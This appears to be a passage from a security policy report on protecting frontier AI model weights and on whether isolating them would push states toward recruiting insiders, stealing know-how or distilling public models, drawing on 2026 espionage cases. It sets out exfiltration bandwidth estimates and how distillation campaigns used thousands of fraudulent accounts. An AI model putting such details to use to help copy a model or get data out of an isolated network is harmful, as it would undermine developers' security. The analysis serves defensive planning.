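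The expulsions of 2022 did far more damage, but they were a response to an invasion. A government that stole a model might not face the same penalty, and no country appears to have expelled officers on that scale over stolen technology. A closer precedent came in July 2020, when the United States closed China's consulate in Houston, citing the need to protect American intellectual property. China closed the American consulate in Chengdu in return. Because retaliation hurts the country that acts first, a threat of mass expulsion over stolen weights may not be very credible.

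Arrests and expulsions probably limit how many operations a state can run more than they deter it from running the one it values most. Few officers have the languages, technical knowledge and visa to approach an AI engineer, and a service can't quickly replace one who has been imprisoned or publicly identified. A state therefore has reason to save these officers for its most important targets. RAND thinks leading cyber powers can run hundreds of tier-4 operations, but these would be much harder to convert from hacking to recruitment.

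Exposure also deters less when it comes after the theft, because a state that has already copied the weights keeps them whatever happens to its officers or consulates. The GE and Tesla operations failed with the attackers having gained almost nothing, because the FBI was involved before either recruiter got what he wanted. In the Tesla case, the FBI's involvement depended on an employee reporting the approach within days. A developer can make such reports more likely by giving staff someone to tell about a strange job offer or an all-expenses-paid conference, and by making clear that they won't lose their clearance or job for reporting it.

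## Reports from AI companies: people targeted and substitutes taken

AI companies now report suspected insiders too. Court papers describe some of the cases, while others come from a company's statement or a security firm's findings. All of them date from a time when most frontier weights were on connected systems, so isolation can't have caused them. But they can show whether outsiders were already working through employees when they could still attack over the network, and what those employees took or allegedly tried to take.

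### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had been an engineer at the company since July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The offence carries up to five years in prison, and he has not yet been tried.

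Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, where people often discussed unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with government. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes more of the FBI's evidence. In August Alfozan allegedly asked one of OpenAI's internal AI tools about its meeting rooms, including where outside partners usually met. In late September someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife, whom prosecutors have not charged, asked for help building a recorder. The room had no camera when the device was installed. OpenAI later added one, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, security staff found a second recording board in a bag he had left in a printer room.

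OpenAI called the recorder "sophisticated", according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), but Gioino's account suggests a simpler device, a thumb-sized commercial circuit board with a microphone and a memory card. OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files from the card, so investigators could not use it to show that the device had recorded a conversation.

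OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. It made this statement while the investigation was still under way, and it has an interest in reassuring its customers. But prosecutors haven't accused him of taking weights either.

The claims about a foreign government came later, and different people made them.

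| Date in 2026 | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October | Prosecutors, in the complaint | One interception charge, with no allegation of spying |
| 13 October | OpenAI | No sign that he took weights, source code or customer data |
| 18 October | Prosecutors, opposing bail | Frequent contact with a Saudi royal; motive left open |
| 19 October | Magistrate Judge Alex Tse | Significant risk of flight, so no bail |
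| November | Defence | Prosecutors admit finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or work as a foreign agent |
| November | Prosecutors | Recordings of OpenAI conversations on his computer; investigation unfinished |
| 24 November | Judge Tse | Release on a $1 million bond |

Prosecutors said in the filing of 18 October that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both. Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets that Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The Saudi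 consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay Alfozan's entire bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the judge comparing this offer to a blank cheque.

The recordings on Alfozan's personal computer may be the most important evidence. According to Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026), which quotes CNBC, prosecutors found dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, many about possible trade secrets. OpenAI thinks the device behind the television was installed around 28 September, so something else must have made the earlier recordings. The company found the device within about two days but, by the prosecutors' account, had missed several weeks of earlier recording.

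Judge Tse released Alfozan with an ankle monitor because the interception charge did not justify keeping him in jail. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). The same report describes Alfozan as a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm. That role could give him his own commercial reasons for wanting to know OpenAI's plans.

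American prosecutors can charge employees who secretly work for a foreign state. In 2019 they brought this charge against two Twitter employees, whom they accused of giving Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents. They also charged one of the two, Ahmad Abouammo, with giving the FBI false documents about payments from a Saudi official, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. A jury later convicted him. Law360's *Ahmad Abouammo, Petitioner v. United States* records that the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 on where prosecutors could try him over the documents. Prosecutors haven't brought the foreign-agent charge against Alfozan, though they still may. For now, his case is evidence of an insider with foreign connections and an unknown motive.

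Isolating the weights would not have protected this conference room. The SL5 draft bans microphones and wireless devices from the shielded rooms that hold enclave terminals, but executives hold most of their meetings elsewhere. Whoever hid the recorder apparently wanted to hear what people at OpenAI were saying, and air-gapping every copy of the weights would not have changed that motive.

### A conviction at Google

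Prosecutors have proved much more against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account. The pages described Google's AI chips, the systems built around them and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison.

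Under American law, economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors don't have to show that the government asked for it. In Ding's case they pointed to his application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China reach international standards in computing infrastructure. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that Chinese intelligence recruited him. He may have acted on his own, expecting China to welcome what he brought.

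According to the indictment, Google first questioned Ding in December 2023, about a year and a half after the copying began. Prosecutors also alleged that he had a colleague scan his badge at an American office while he was in China. This should fail at the entrance to an enclave that checks who is carrying the badge, but Ding didn't need to enter one because he took documents from the ordinary corporate network, where engineers have to be able to read them.

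### False applicants and former spies on the payroll

An outsider without a helper inside a company can try to get hired there. Before it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had been, and expected to keep being, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Constantin (2026) quotes this passage in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* and reports that Anthropic also warned that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join.

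Companies fill such documents with things that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the warning about pressure on staff is one of these. The statement about false identities is stronger evidence because Anthropic said this had already happened. But the company did not say in that passage how many applicants there were or who, if anyone, had sent them. They could be intelligence officers, ordinary fraudsters, or people like the North Korean remote workers, who mostly want a salary.

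Constantin also relays a Financial Times investigation into how AI companies are responding. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence for jobs that involve monitoring staff. OpenAI keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, and walls off parts of its offices with what the newspaper calls "tented spaces". Meta's Superintelligence Lab is in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Some of this comes from unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans.

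With these measures, the companies seem to be protecting know-how at least as much as weights. A tent or a closed building does little to protect a file on a server, but it stops people from overhearing a conversation or reading a whiteboard. The companies started protecting know-how before they isolated their weights. OpenAI hired its head of corporate security, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, in August 2025.

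The hiring will also make later cases harder to interpret. If a company isolates its weights in 2028 and then reports more spies, some of the increase may be due to the investigators it hired in 2025 and 2026.

### Hackers who posed as AI experts

One 2026 campaign resembled human targeting but was carried out over the internet. The security firm Proofpoint found that a group it links to China had sent emails in the names of real people in American AI policy, as Stan (2026) reports in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*. In February the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think tank analyst for comments on the military use of Claude, the company's AI model. From July they used the names of two former American officials to invite experts to join a policy panel that did not exist. Later messages carried malware or tried to obtain passwords.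 China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking.

The group targeted fewer than ten people, and Proofpoint thinks it was more interested in learning how the United States makes AI policy than in stealing technology. The campaign is therefore weak evidence about weight theft. It counts as a remote attack because the hackers deceived people from a distance, without help from anyone at the target. An air gap would block this kind of attack on weights, because a stolen email password wouldn't give the attackers access to an isolated enclave.

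### What the cases imply about displacement

The table keeps the four sets of events apart by how firmly anyone has established them.

| Case | Standing of the evidence | What the person sought | State involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer | Jury verdict | Designs for AI chips and computing clusters | Intent to benefit China; no proof of recruitment |
| OpenAI recorder | Untested charge | Executives' conversations, according to prosecutors | Alleged contacts; no spying charge |
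| False applicants at Anthropic | Company statement | Jobs; further aims unknown | Unknown |
| Emails in experts' names | Security firm's findings | Logins of policy experts | Attributed to China |

None of these four cases is known to have involved an attempt to steal model weights. The Google and OpenAI cases concern employees and know-how, and both began while a remote attack on the weights was still possible. They are evidence that people inside AI companies already take secrets, or allegedly try to, even when the weights are not air-gapped. The four cases are weaker evidence about states, because only the last has been publicly attributed to a state-linked group, and that group did not use an insider.

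The arrest at OpenAI came while developers were still planning to isolate their weights, so it doesn't show that isolation has made spies switch methods. This weakens one common argument for the displacement warning. If anything, the cases suggest a level of insider activity that would continue whether or not developers isolate their weights. In the earlier example, a state that valued the weights highly was already recruiting insiders while the network was open, and isolation gave it little reason to do more.

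The cases don't refute the warning either. Nobody has yet observed what happens after a leading developer closes its network, and public cases are so rare that even a large change could go unnoticed. Suppose that an average of two insider cases come to light each year, independently of each other, and that isolation doubles this rate to four. There would be a 14% chance of seeing four or more cases in a year even at the old rate, and a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer at the new one. Companies could make a change easier to detect by sharing counts of suspicious approaches and false applications, most of which never reach a court or newspaper.

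### Why know-how can't go in an enclave

Ding's documents and the conversations at OpenAI are examples of what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. Unlike weights, these insights are spread across people and systems. Researchers have to discuss them to do their jobs, so a company that locked them away completely would stop its own research.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights are so small that a few lines of code, a glimpse of a screen or a brief conversation can pass them on. Suppose a researcher mentions at a conference that a cheaper training method works if the model trains for twice as long. A rival who had given up on that method now knows it is worth trying again, and may save months of failed experiments. The researcher might not realise they have given anything away, and no monitoring system would record it.

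Other know-how is bulkier. Ding took 2,000 pages because the design of a computing cluster is too detailed to convey in conversation, and much engineering skill comes only with practice. Even so, those pages contain a tiny amount of data compared with a set of weights. The table gives rough sizes, assuming 3,000 characters to a page and ordinary compressed speech.

| Material | Size | Time over a link capped at 100 kilobits a second |
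|---|---|---|
| A page of notes | 3 kilobytes | A quarter of a second |
| 2,000 pages of text | 6 megabytes | 8 minutes |
| A recording of a one-hour meeting | 14 megabytes | 19 minutes |
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | About 5 years |

A cap that makes weights almost impossible to steal over the network therefore does not protect documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways of attacking insights, and the main defence they recommend is compartmentalisation, which the Manhattan Project also used. If fewer people and machines hold all of an important technique, a spy or a careless talker is more likely to give away only part of it.

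The lower levels of protection are close to what a careful company already does. The higher levels would change researchers' daily lives through isolated offices and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some may also need government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights, because the restrictions apply to everyone who knows the insights rather than to one set of files.

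They also accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought the weights were in more danger. That could be a sensible use of money today, but it also gives an attacker a reason to go after the insights. If a developer follows this plan, recruiters may well shift their attention from its weight custodians to its researchers.

### How good a substitute is know-how?

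The value of an insight depends on the computing power available to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress cuts the requirement to an eighth. A state with an eighth of a leading developer's computing power could match that developer's training if it obtained two years' worth of insights that it didn't already have.

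This is a best case for the thief. The state would also need the data and engineers, and it would have to understand the techniques well enough to adapt them. Some of what it stole would be in published papers within months, and its own researchers would have discovered some of the rest. A state with few chips would gain much less from the techniques, because using them means training a new model, which takes far more computing power than running a stolen one.

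Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that stealing the weights can also reveal some of the insights that went into them. But knowing how a developer trained a model doesn't provide its weights, so know-how is more useful to a state building its own AI industry than to one that wants a particular capability this year.

In the earlier example, a human operation against isolated weights worth 1,000 returned 90 after costs. Suppose an operation against know-how also costs 60 but succeeds half the time, because the recruit only has to talk. A recruiter would then do better to target know-how if it is worth more than 300, or three tenths as much as the weights. If a two-person rule has already made stealing the weights unprofitable, the state has a reason to seek any know-how worth more than 120.

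These figures are invented, but the higher success rate fits the experts' judgement that even amateurs could get know-how from human sources. Stricter control of the enclave would not reduce this kind of target displacement.

States can also get some know-how without spying, by hiring researchers. A Saudi royal, for example, allegedly tried to hire Alfozan for an AI initiative. A new employer can't lawfully ask for a former employer's secrets, but it can benefit from a researcher's general skill and judgement about which ideas are worth trying. For a rich state, a generous salary may be cheaper than an intelligence operation, and it carries no risk of prison.

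### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, the other substitute, requires no access to the company's staff or files. The copier sends many questions to the model through its public service, records the answers, and trains another model to give similar answers to the same questions. If the questions cover a skill well, the new model gains much of that skill.

Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in September 2026 that AI companies based in China were extracting capabilities from American frontier models. In February, Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, few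 enough for many of the accounts to look like ordinary heavy users.

These are accusations against companies, and they don't show that Chinese intelligence gave up on stealing weights. Distillation of public models also began before developers isolated their weights. As with the insider cases, it shows that a substitute is already in use, so an attacker who can no longer reach the weights is more likely to turn to it.

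Evidence on the quality of the copies is mixed. In 2023 researchers led by Arnav Gudibande trained smaller models to imitate ChatGPT. The copies sounded convincing but closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples did not cover well. In January 2025 DeepSeek got much better results copying its own reasoning model, R1. It trained a model roughly a twentieth of R1's size on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The smaller model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A model of the same size that learned by trial and error, without R1's examples, scored 47%.

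DeepSeek had an advantage over an outsider because it could see all of R1's reasoning. American developers usually hide most of their models' reasoning and show only a summary, and their terms forbid using the answers to build a competitor. A copier also needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it. So distillation can transfer a large part of a chosen skill to a developer that is already strong, but it doesn't reproduce the original model.

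Its other limitation is that the copier must be able to use the model. Only an insider could send questions to an isolated internal model. A set of 800,000 answers of 5,000 words each would take up about 24 gigabytes, little more than 1% of the size of the weights. Someone would still have to get the text out of the isolated research network, but it would fit on a cheap memory stick, and a 100-kilobit-per-second link would carry it in about three weeks. A developer that guards only against the theft of large files could overlook this. Removing the model's intermediate reasoning from results, as the SL5 draft suggests, would help because that reasoning is much of what makes the answers useful for training.

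### Which substitute a state would choose

A state's best choice depends mainly on what it lacks.

| Target | What the state gains | What it still needs | Effect of isolating the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of an internal model | The full model at once | Computing power to run it | Protects them directly |
| Answers from a public model | Part of the model's abilities, after release | A strong model of its own and chips for training | None |
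| Know-how | Better models of its own, over several generations | Chips, data and engineers | Little or none |
| Experienced staff, hired openly | Skill and judgement | Money and a laboratory they want to join | None |

For a state with a capable AI industry, answers from public models seem easier to substitute for stolen weights than know-how. Collecting them requires no agent and risks little more than losing accounts. Know-how is more valuable over the long run, but getting it secretly usually requires an insider. A developer that knows how its rival trains models can also make better use of the rival's answers.

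Easy distillation might even protect employees. Suppose a developer's internal model has weights worth 1,000 at the start, their value halves every year, the developer releases the model after six months, and a distilled copy is 80% as useful as the original. The copy would then be worth about 570. A state that expects to have this copy anyway would gain only about 430 more by stealing the weights. The human operation, with its 15% chance of success and cost of 60, would have an expected net return of about 5 instead of 90, so the state would have almost no reason to run it.

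If developers and governments stop distillation, the weights become more valuable to anyone who can't copy the model another way, and so does an employee who can reach them. Stopping it could still be worthwhile, because it denies rivals a cheap and nearly risk-free way to gain capability. But a developer that closes its network and blocks distillation in the same year would remove two of the easiest alternatives to recruiting its staff, so it should have its vetting and two-person rules in place first.
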